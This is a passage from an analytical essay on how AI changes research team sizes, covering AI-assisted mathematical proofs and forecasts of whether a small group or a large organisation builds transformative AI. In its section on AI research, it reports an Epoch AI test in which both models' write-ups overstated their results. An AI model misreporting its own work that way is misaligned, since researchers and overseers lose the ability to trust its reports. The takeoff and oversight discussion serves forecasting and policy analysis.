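The recovery in solo papers that Alsudais found on arXiv has also started across science. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) studied a database of more than 300 million works. The share of papers with one author had been falling for decades. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the trend shifted upwards in 23 of 26 fields, though the share itself began to rise in only 11 of them. In computer science, the yearly change in the share increased by about 1.7 percentage points, enough to turn a fall of one point a year into a rise of 0.7.

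The pattern across fields fits the idea that AI is replacing co-authors. The shift toward solo papers was large in mathematics, psychology and computer science, where co-authors often write, code or analyse data, but close to zero in chemistry and physics, where co-authors often run equipment. Engineering had the largest shift, but most of it disappeared when Matsui looked only at journals and conferences that the database had covered continuously. Solo authorship also recovered among people who had never published alone before, so newcomers who prefer to work alone cannot explain the recovery.

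In Matsui's data, researchers who wrote solo papers after 2022 stayed as close to their earlier joint work as other researchers did, and the range of their papers was about 23% narrower. If AI had freed them from the burden of knowledge, they would probably have branched out into subjects that used to require a partner. They seem instead to have used AI for labour, doing alone part of what they already knew how to do with others. The data end in 2025, so they mostly reflect models much weaker than today's, and later papers could look different.

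In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured AI use in each paper by statistically estimating how much of the text a language model had substantially rewritten, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among 48,968 papers that the publisher PLoS released after ChatGPT's launch, they estimate that a score of 1 rather than 0 is associated with a 21.3% smaller team. Among 14,583 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, the figure is 38.4%, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

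The typical difference is smaller than these percentages suggest, because they compare a paper with no AI-written text to one that AI rewrote from beginning to end, and most papers score close to zero. At PLoS, a more realistic increase of 0.1 in the score would go with teams about 2.4% smaller, or one author fewer across seven six-author papers. Zhang and colleagues also matched papers with high scores to similar papers with low ones. At PLoS, the high-scoring papers averaged 5.81 authors and the low-scoring papers 6.07. The study excluded solo papers, so it would miss any project that AI had reduced from two authors to one.

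The association doesn't show that AI made the teams smaller. Small teams may instead turn to AI because they have nobody who writes well in English. Some papers also scored above zero before ChatGPT existed, so a particular style of writing can raise the score without any use of AI. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for factors including the authors' earlier team sizes, publication records and countries, but they could not adjust for unmeasured factors, such as how much laboratory work a project needed.

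Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied how research teams divided their work before and after ChatGPT's release. They used 117,211 papers from 2018 to 2025 in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks authors to state who did what, using 14 standard roles such as software, supervision and data curation. After the release, fewer people took part in each kind of task than the earlier trend predicted, particularly in developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Each person also took on a narrower range of tasks and overlapped less with colleagues.

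So researchers worked more independently within their teams, but they also became more specialised. In Jones's theory, specialisation is one of the better signs that the burden of knowledge is growing. If AI can also increase specialisation, perhaps by letting one person handle a whole task without help, specialisation will be a less reliable sign from now on.

Bianchini and Coroama date the change by ChatGPT's release and don't observe which teams used it, so anything else that changed in late 2022, most obviously the end of the pandemic, could have contributed. They found that teams whose members had never worked together before changed much more than teams of old collaborators. A new habit of filling in the journal's form is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected both groups. But the kinds of projects that bring strangers together may have changed after the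 pandemic.

A stronger test would compare fields that AI reached with fields it didn't. Agrawal and colleagues could compare Soviet-rich and Soviet-poor fields of mathematics, but ChatGPT became available to every field on the same day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of one person achieving with AI what once seemed beyond any team. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis says that all the zeros that determine the primes lie on a single vertical line. Many other mathematical results assume that it is true.

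In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described an attempt at the hypothesis by Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician. He asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are AI agents that each take on part of a job. They tested ideas numerically and reviewed one another's proofs, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

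Claude made progress on a problem related to the hypothesis, though it didn't prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2% by combining a recent series of papers with an older one by the mathematician Enrico Bombieri. Jones expects people to need partners to combine knowledge from separate sources, and Sumner knew none of the material that Claude combined.

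He didn't need much money either. Claude produced 31 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models write. At an assumed price of $50 per million, they would cost about $1,550, not counting the text Claude read. He did need other people to check the result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude on a version that a computer could check. Two outside experts examined the paper.

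Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. Three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

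Alpöge said his proof of the Riemann hypothesis took up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Instead of an ordinary paper, he released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had found every step valid. Others, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly.

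Luke Sernau and collaborators then rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, and the new version passed the same kind of check. People have also begun to write explanations that mathematicians can read. Understanding the proof is taking many more people than the one who found it with an AI.

### Whether the proof was a lone breakthrough

The proof is certainly a breakthrough, because mathematicians can now use results that they previously had to label as conditional. It is less clear whether Alpöge did the decisive work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge made a lone breakthrough if the decisive work was choosing the approach, but no human did that work if it was completing the proof.

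The simplest description is that the proof needed only one mathematician and that an AI did a large share of the mathematics. If Claude is a tool like any other, the proof counts as a lone breakthrough. That is a reasonable way to count people, but it overlooks that Claude, unlike a telescope, can suggest ideas to the person using it. We could also count everyone who built Claude, but then nobody who used a computer in the past fifty years could have made a lone breakthrough.

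Alpöge is an insider, with a doctorate in mathematics and a connection to Harvard, and he has worked at Anthropic since 2024. The company gave him the model and presumably the compute. A mathematician with the same idea but no such employer might have had to wait for a good enough model to go on sale, or find the money for six weeks of heavy use.

It is uncertain how much Alpöge's expertise contributed. Sumner, who has no mathematical training, got a real but smaller result, while Alpöge got the whole hypothesis. But Alpöge worked on it later and for much longer, possibly with a better model. His expertise may have been very valuable, or the model may have improved a great deal in two months.

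Another result from the same week suggests that the models matter more than the particular people who use them. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released computer-checked proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. This question, which is related to the P versus NP problem in computer science, had been open since 1979. Because two companies answered it almost simultaneously, removing any one researcher would probably have delayed the answer very little.

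VentureBeat also mentions a 16-year-old high school student who solved several combinatorial conjectures (problems about counting and arranging objects) with an AI system she set up and ran from her laptop. She is an outsider who can't have spent ten years reaching the research frontier, so her case is better evidence than Alpöge's that AI can lift the burden of knowledge from a newcomer. It is weaker evidence about breakthroughs. Mathematicians have proposed thousands of combinatorial conjectures, and many are open mainly because few people have tried them. Solving several is impressive, but it does not necessarily change what other researchers do.

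Her laptop probably did little of the computing, since the strongest AI models run in data centres and users reach them over the internet. She may have needed only a subscription, which is a much lower barrier than buying processors but makes her depend on a company for the model.

### Why AI research is a harder test

Mathematics suits a researcher working alone with AI because a computer can check the result. Machine learning has no equivalent check for whether a new training method works. Someone has to run experiments, compare the method fairly with the best alternatives and decide whether the difference matters. A researcher who can test only two methods a day gains little from an AI that produces a hundred plausible ones.

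Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Although the models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

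*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, gave AI agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects judged the results and rejected both.

These tests were small, covering one method and two questions between them, and the models have improved since. They also measured AI working by itself. A lone researcher using AI would choose the question, notice when an experiment had gone wrong and throw out bad ideas, so the AI's failures are only weak evidence that a person working with it would fail too.

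AI may be able to replace a team's junior members first. If agents can do the engineering but can't yet tell a good result from a bad one, a senior researcher can manage with fewer junior colleagues. A beginner gains less, because she may not notice when the AI's write-up is wrong. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work on a project, but checking the result still takes six years of training. She would finish projects faster once she was trained, but her burden of knowledge would be no lighter, because she would have to study for just as long before her first one.

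With Lean, a student who can't follow her AI's proof can still check it by running a program, as long as the program states the right theorem. Results in AI research could become similarly easy to check in areas with a clear score and a test that takes little compute, such as the training speed records that Muon broke, but probably not for methods that need testing on giant models.

### One person with many agents

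Lemire (2026), in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, expects AI to make research teams much smaller. A professor used to describe a research programme, win a grant for it and hire graduate students to carry it out over several years. Lemire, who studies software performance, argues that a good research plan is also a good prompt, so the professor can now have an AI carry it out. He predicts that the number of solo authors will rise significantly and that access to the best AI will matter far more than having many well-paid students. He adds that counting authors may not reveal the change, because papers are losing their meaning, but that people will find it easier to credit major discoveries to one person.

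The recovery in solo papers is consistent with Lemire's forecast, though Matsui stresses that they are still a small minority. The forecast is most convincing where carrying out the plan mostly takes thinking, coding or writing. Lemire expects AI to run more and more physical experiments too, but a professor who no longer needs students will still need a laboratory, or processors if she works on AI. His argument also assumes that the professor has a good plan, so it applies better to people who have already reached the frontier of their field than to those still learning what they need to get there.

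Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, seem to predict the opposite. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, they argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI agents working together. They think groups have three advantages. Members with different methods search more of the possible solutions. Groups are slower to settle on a wrong answer that looks promising at first. And some members can be cautious while others take risks, which is hard for one mind to do at once.

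Their best example is the cause of stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed excess acid for decades, especially after an influential 1954 study appeared to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept studying bacteria anyway and turned out to be right. If everyone had responded to the evidence in the same way, the field might have dropped the correct explanation.

Singer and Garzino Demo's argument is compatible with Lemire's, because one person can direct a large group of agents, as Sumner did. Before AI, every member of a team was a person. If Singer and Garzino Demo are right, teams could remain essential to discovery even as the number of people in them falls to one.

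The difficulty is making the agents different enough. Suppose each of 60 agents has a 2% chance of finding a solution. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

If they all think alike and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 2%. Copies of one model with the same training are probably somewhere in between. Singer and Garzino Demo acknowledge that they want more diversity than current multi-agent systems have. A team of people with different educations might therefore keep an advantage over a much larger number of identical agents, especially on problems where the obvious approaches have all failed. But Claude's subagents found something that generations of number theorists had missed, so copies of one model can be diverse enough for some hard problems.

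The same calculation applies to science as a whole. If thousands of lone researchers ask the same model which approach to try, they may together explore fewer ideas than a smaller number of teams did before. Breakthroughs might then not become more common, even though each researcher would be better equipped than a lone researcher used to be.

### Who gets to use the best models

AI companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, and they may never release some of them. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, argues that this gives the companies' own researchers a significant advantage. He says the best models, the software around them and the compute to run them are available to only a select few.

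The results of 2026 mostly support him. Sumner used an unreleased model, and other individual researchers who announced major work with AI that November also had connections to AI developers. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who proposed a quantum theory of gravity that physicists are still disputing, is on OpenAI's reasoning team. Nathaniel Craig, who worked with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a long-standing problem in particle physics, was a visiting scientist at the company. Both also had years of training in physics, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from their access to OpenAI.

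However, an earlier result by Alpöge shows that a released model can be enough. In July he used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem. Matsui, an academic in Kobe, was using the same model that month to help with his code. In principle, he or anyone else with access could have disproved the conjecture first.

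Checking the answer didn't require a special model either. The conjecture implies that a system of a certain kind never turns two different inputs into the same output. Alpöge's system turns both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) into (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone who knows high school math could confirm with pencil and paper. Other mathematicians validated the result within a day.

Insiders' advantage therefore depends on how long they have a model to themselves and how quickly they use it. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, its staff can try the most famous problems first, and many of the easiest successes will be gone by the time outsiders get it. An outsider would then find it harder to be first, even if she could do far more than any outsider before her. The delay would matter less on obscure problems, which the company's researchers may never try.

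AI researchers need more than access to the model once it comes out. A mathematician who gets it six months late can do everything with it that Alpöge could, except be first, but an AI researcher who asks it for a better training method still can't test the answer at full scale.

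## Who builds transformative AI: the rival forecasts and a worked estimate

The cost of full-scale tests would hardly matter if transformative AI needed very little compute. Some forecasters expect a few people to find a simple method that everyone else has missed and run it on ordinary hardware. Others expect a large organisation to build transformative AI, which is the fifth step of the argument from the burden of knowledge. The two camps disagree mostly about what people still have to invent, and much less about how long researchers have to study.

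### The small-group forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended an early version of this forecast in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. "Local" means that one project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. *Tracing the steps* describes his 2011 version, "a brain in a box in a basement", in which an AI starts very small and improves by rewriting its own code.

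Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses chess as an example of better software making up for slower hardware. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 on a computer about a fifth as fast. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should win about 95% of the points. But Yudkowsky notes that chess programs improved especially quickly once programmers began to share their code, so chess is a poor example of progress by one group working in secret.

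Yudkowsky expected AI to speed up its own improvement. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers ran on those computers, the second doubling would take 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on, and all the doublings together would take no more than 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't take these numbers literally, but he thinks research should go much faster once its results make the researchers faster. This feedback would help whoever first has AIs that can do research, which could easily be a large company.

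Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, revived the small-group forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), and his version doesn't depend on this feedback. He believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects it to come from an undiscovered method with a "simple(ish) core", and thinks AI built this way would train from scratch on roughly one consumer graphics processor. Taking the method from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence would, he estimates, need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. He guesses that the method will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

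The 30 person-years cover only the last stage, which begins when the method first does something impressive. Byrnes expects most of the work to come before that, and he points out that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns. So he isn't predicting that ten people could start today and finish in three years.

His main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet it lets people farm, do science and run companies, none of which our ancestors on the savannah had to do. A person can learn to operate a new kind of robot in a few hours, without any change to the brain's design.

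He also thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation produces useful abilities quickly, but he expects it to stop producing gains at about the level of existing human knowledge. An AI that learned as the brain does would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a good human player takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes little more. Until it was nearly finished, this kind of AI would look worse than a language model, and few people would notice it.

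Byrnes's estimate of the compute is the weakest part of his forecast. He predicts that the method would need a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022, and he uses GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as the benchmark. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² operations, which would take one data-centre processor about 14,000 hours and cost about $42,000, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and $3 an hour. Ten processors, roughly the number he expects researchers to use, would finish in two months. A consumer card managing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about six years, so his claim about a single card implies an even smaller total. But he derives the estimate from his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and he says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that the existing theories contradict one another.

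### Why nobody has found it already

If such a method existed, somebody would probably have found it already, because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they became possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak comparisons, because few people were trying to improve suitcases, while thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better AI methods.

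He also argued that a problem can resist everyone for a long time and still have an elegant solution. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved it, and even the shortened version of their proof is very long. Somebody may yet find an elegant proof, but for now the example doesn't support his argument.

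Byrnes considers the cortex a better answer than any of these cases. The cortex shows that a learning algorithm unlike today's can produce general intelligence, but people may still have to build many cruder and more expensive versions before they can discover that algorithm.

### Whether the last stretch would be short

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argues in his reply to Byrnes that somebody will have a cruder version of the new method first, will probably combine it with language models, and will need enormous amounts of compute to make it work. He expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The cruder version, running on a big cluster, could already automate large parts of AI research. A large organisation would then build transformative AI first, even if Byrnes is right about the finished method.

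Greenblatt also doubts that AI with a simple core would be quick to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, but researchers needed many years to develop them.

He also uses Go to estimate how far apart good and superhuman performance are. Judging by DeepMind's programs, ten times as much compute buys an improvement of two to four standard deviations, measured against the spread of human players. Going from a good player, two standard deviations above the middle, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 would therefore take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that is matching top human experts, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If compute alone had to cover the same distance at that rate, the increase would be:

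10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times

If we start from the $42,000 that Byrnes's figures imply, the bill would be about $1.6 billion. Better algorithms would reduce it, but finding them takes time, during which richer competitors could catch up.

Another commenter reached a similar conclusion by arguing that evolution builds brains through small changes that each have to be useful, so a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. A third reader disagreed because copying a finished design is different from developing one. Engineers improved the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that partial versions will exist but expects them to do nothing that language models can't already do.

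Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), which examines how much refinement language models had needed. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better core algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. As a check, he used nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, about 600 times cheaper than the original, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly breaks this down into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the hardware and 8 for better data.

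He concludes that researchers get close to the limits of a method fairly quickly, so a new one could mature fast. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and he has never trained a language model. The breakdown also counts against small groups, because data is its largest item and companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts. Byrnes answers that brain-like AI wouldn't get its abilities from training data, but this is true only if he is right about the method.

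### What language models have done since

Byrnes predicted in June 2025 that language models would remain "a mundane productivity enhancer", like a search engine or a programming tool, and would never work the way human researchers do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with that prediction. It also went beyond existing human knowledge, where he expected imitation to fail.

Byrnes could reply that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers, and that his own test was much broader. He said AI would have to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help, and a proof doesn't meet that test. Epoch AI's experiment in October 2026 also suggests that language models aren't yet good at inventing training methods. Byrnes's view is still possible, but it should seem less likely than it did when he published it.

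His forecast is also about superintelligence, a higher bar than transformative AI. Language models could transform society and still be unable to run a company alone. In that case he would be right about their limits, and a large organisation would have built transformative AI anyway.

### The large-organisation forecast

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that progress comes from many small improvements, which no small team could make alone. Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that funds work on AI risk, recorded his view that complex systems usually improve through changes to many details and rarely through one big change of design. Innovations also tend to be useful only within an industry. Google's software, for example, gave it an advantage over its direct competitors, but not over every other company.

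Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson comparing the small-team scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot". Within days or months, the team would have to become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, including everyone else's AI. One of Hanson's fifteen objections is that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research.

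That objection looks weak in hindsight, because the transformer appeared a year later and made a very large difference. Hanson also told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. But another of his objections, that better hardware drives better algorithms, still looks right, since the transformer's advantage grows with the compute it uses.

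Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took over the case for gradual progress with his essay *Takeoff Speeds*, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He expects AI to become economically important well before it becomes superintelligent. Byrnes quotes, and rejects, one version of this forecast, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year. Gradual progress favours large organisations, because each improvement brings in money that the leaders can spend on the next one. A secret project in a basement would compete with companies whose AI was already almost as good.

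Recent data support the emphasis on compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that some developers use compute more efficiently than others. At the frontier, though, differences in training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. If companies of that size struggle to keep up, a group of ten has very little chance of doing so with the same methods. But these figures cover only language models, so they can't show what would happen with a new method.

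Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it could account for most of what people usually call algorithmic progress. A student who can think of a new algorithm still can't pay thousands of experts to write training examples.

The newest reason to expect a large organisation to win is that AI can now help to develop AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a leading company uses its own models to speed up its research until they can do nearly all of it. Byrnes says the scenario involves millions of person-years of research between AI that looks promising and superintelligence, whereas he estimates at most 30. AI would do most of that work, so the company able to run the most copies could do the most research. Both forecasts have the world changing within months,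 but they differ on whether a few people could do the final stretch of research.

It is uncertain how much automated researchers could speed up AI progress without more processors. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past algorithms would have improved as much if companies hadn't been building data centres at the same time. If not, large numbers of automated researchers would run short of compute for their experiments, and progress would be slower than in *AI 2027*. That would make takeoff less sudden, but it wouldn't help small groups, because they have the least compute.

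### Few lines of code, few ideas

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, is the best-known person to pursue AI in the belief that he could make a difference himself. In 2019 he announced that he would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) because he thought he had "a non-negligible chance of making a difference" (quoted in Willison, 2019). *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022) quotes an interview in which Carmack predicts that the program for AGI will have tens of thousands of lines, not millions, and that "conceivably one individual could write" it. Since 2022 he has run a startup, Keen Technologies, where he works with the AI researcher Richard Sutton, according to the profile *John Carmack*.

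Carmack may well be right about the length of the program. The code for training a language model is also quite short, yet frontier models are still expensive to build. A short program can also take a very long time to find. If one trusts his judgement, his prediction is therefore good evidence that general intelligence doesn't need a huge team of programmers, but it is little evidence about whether one person will discover what to write.

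Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet as a student and later co-founded OpenAI, calls the present "the age of research", according to Auryth's *Beyond scaling*. The phrase implies that new ideas matter more than they did when companies could rely on making models bigger, but not that those ideas will come from people without money. Auryth also mentions Yann LeCun, who thinks language models are fundamentally the wrong approach. His bet against them comes to $1.03 billion, so even a small group working on it would be well funded.

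### A three-factor estimate

A small group outside the frontier laboratories could build transformative AI first if three things happened. Transformative AI would have to need a new method, the group would have to find that method, and it would have to build the system before anyone else copied the idea. The chance of all three is:

P(new method needed) × P(small group finds it, if needed) × P(group builds the system first, if it finds the method)

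This sets the chance of a small group winning with existing methods near zero, since a single frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The two sets of inputs in the table illustrate how the calculation works, and nobody has measured any of them.

| | Sceptical of small groups | Favourable to small groups |
|---|---|---|
| A new method is needed | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A small group outside the frontier laboratories finds it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
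| The group builds the system before others copy it | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Overall chance | 0.3% | 18% |

The first input depends mainly on how capable language models can become. Someone who thinks they are already close to transforming society might choose 0.3 or less, while Byrnes would presumably choose a value near 0.9, at least for superintelligence.

Timing also matters, because a new method can't be decisive if it arrives too late. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026) applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that predicts how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. If the last big advance was t years ago, the chance of another one like it within x years is x / (t + x). The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the chance of an equally important method is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. The estimate uses nothing but the date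 of the last advance, so it is only a starting point. But it suggests that language models have a good chance of reaching transformative AI first if they need only a few more years.

The burden of knowledge matters mainly for the second input, because it could easily affect who finds the method. It has no effect on whether a new method is necessary, and it affects the final race only if the group lacks some essential skill, as Ted Hoff did at Intel. Someone who wanted to base AI on the brain would have to know both machine learning and a lot of neuroscience, and Byrnes estimates there are about 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works. But he thinks researchers will need most of these only after they understand the main idea, and a language model could help them find what they need.

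The share of AI papers that had a single author in 2021, 3%, is the wrong base rate for the second input. Using it with the other favourable inputs would reduce the overall chance from 18% to about 1%. But a small group can have up to ten people, and most AI papers have no more than ten authors. The figure also covers ordinary papers, while small groups do much better among the methods that changed the field. And it includes people at large companies, such as Noam Shazeer at Google, whose solo papers are not evidence about outsiders.

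The main methods are a better guide. If we again leave out Muon and the Tiny Recursive Model, four of the six remaining methods in the earlier table came from universities, which would suggest an input of about 0.67. But all four date from 2015 or before, when companies employed far fewer AI researchers, and the two later ones came from Google and DeepSeek. An input between 0.2 and 0.5 therefore seems reasonable, though six cases are too few for a precise figure.

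The third input depends on how quickly competitors would notice and copy the method. Alexander argues that frontier laboratories could give any new method enough compute almost immediately, because they have already built the data centres. Scaling up took most of the years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and nobody would have to repeat it. Muon's history is encouraging for inventors but discouraging for rivals of the big companies, since Moonshot was training large models with it within months and OpenAI soon hired Keller Jordan.

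AI developers can also match a capability more easily once they know it is possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability might fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The group is most likely to win if the last stretch is too short for copying to matter. At Byrnes's upper figure of 30 person-years, ten people would need three years. A company that noticed and assigned 300 people could finish in about five weeks if the work divided perfectly. It wouldn't, but even a year would be fast enough to beat the group. If the last stretch took only one person-year, the ten people would finish in five weeks, probably before anyone had noticed. So even if Byrnes is right about the method, it is uncertain whether its inventors would finish first.

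The favourable estimate is 60 times the sceptical one. The first input accounts for a factor of 3, the second for 2.5 and the third for 8, so the second input, which the burden of knowledge affects most, contributes least to the gap. If a growing burden halved a small group's chance of finding the method, the favourable estimate would fall from 18% to 9%. Lowering the third input from 0.4 to 0.05 instead would reduce it to about 2%.

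The inputs also tend to rise and fall together. A method that runs on cheap hardware is easier for outsiders both to find and to finish, so it would be a mistake to average each input separately. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a world like the favourable column and 90% to one like the sceptical column. The overall chance is then:

0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 0.3% ≈ 2.1%

Averaging the inputs before multiplying them would give only 0.7%. Nearly all of the 2.1% comes from the favourable world, so the estimate depends mostly on how likely one thinks it is that a cheap, undiscovered method exists.

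Hanson reasons similarly in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) and arrives at "much less than one percent". He multiplies together the rarity of very large technical advances, of technologies that improve abilities across the board, and of powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. His scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, so his figure should be lower than an estimate that covers only who builds the system.

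### What each forecast means for oversight

If transformative AI needs huge data centres, governments have only a few companies to watch. The buildings are hard to hide, and inspectors could ask what is running in them. Inspectors would also have to look at how companies use their models internally, because in a scenario like *AI 2027* the most important work happens before any public release.

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He thinks monitoring large data centres would then help only slightly. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. His forecast implies 2 × 10²² operations, which is 500 times fewer. A threshold low enough to cover that would also cover any project with about $42,000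 to spend on processors, including a lot of harmless academic research.

Byrnes doesn't expect governments to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results, and he considers discussing such regulation a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models could help researchers trying to replace them, who can present their work as the safer alternative. He would rather people develop safety techniques for brain-like AI now, while it still looks irrelevant.

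In Greenblatt's version, data-centre oversight has an important but temporary role. If the new method first works on a big cluster, inspectors could see it there, and governments would have perhaps a year or more before it ran on a gaming card. So even someone who expects the final method to need little computing power has a reason to support monitoring large clusters.

For oversight, the amount of compute a project uses matters more than the number of people working on it. A frontier laboratory that found a method needing only ten processors could use it without causing unusual activity at its data centres. Ten people with a rich backer and a huge cluster would be much easier to spot.

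### Observations that should change the estimate

Further success by language models should lower the first input. The most informative result would be a language model inventing a training method as good as the best human ones, because the frontier laboratories' own AI could then probably find whatever new method was needed. If language models stopped improving despite much more compute, the first input should rise. Alexander expects the laboratories to respond by trying proposals they already know about, and to resume progress after a few months of confusion. A stall that lasted for years would be a much better sign for outsiders.

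If a small model beat language models at one kind of puzzle, the estimate should change little, because the Tiny Recursive Model came close to doing that without affecting the main systems. But the second and third inputs should both rise if a single method used little compute to learn many unrelated tasks from scratch and improved faster with added compute than transformers do.

The third input should fall if companies keep adopting outsiders' methods within months and hiring the inventors. It should rise if promising researchers outside the laboratories stop publishing, although that would also make them harder for forecasters to notice.

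Byrnes said in 2025 that a new method was probably at least five years away, so its absence so far is not evidence against his view. He also expects the method to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so even a decade without visible progress would be only moderate evidence against his view. Forecasters can learn more from what language models do in the meantime.
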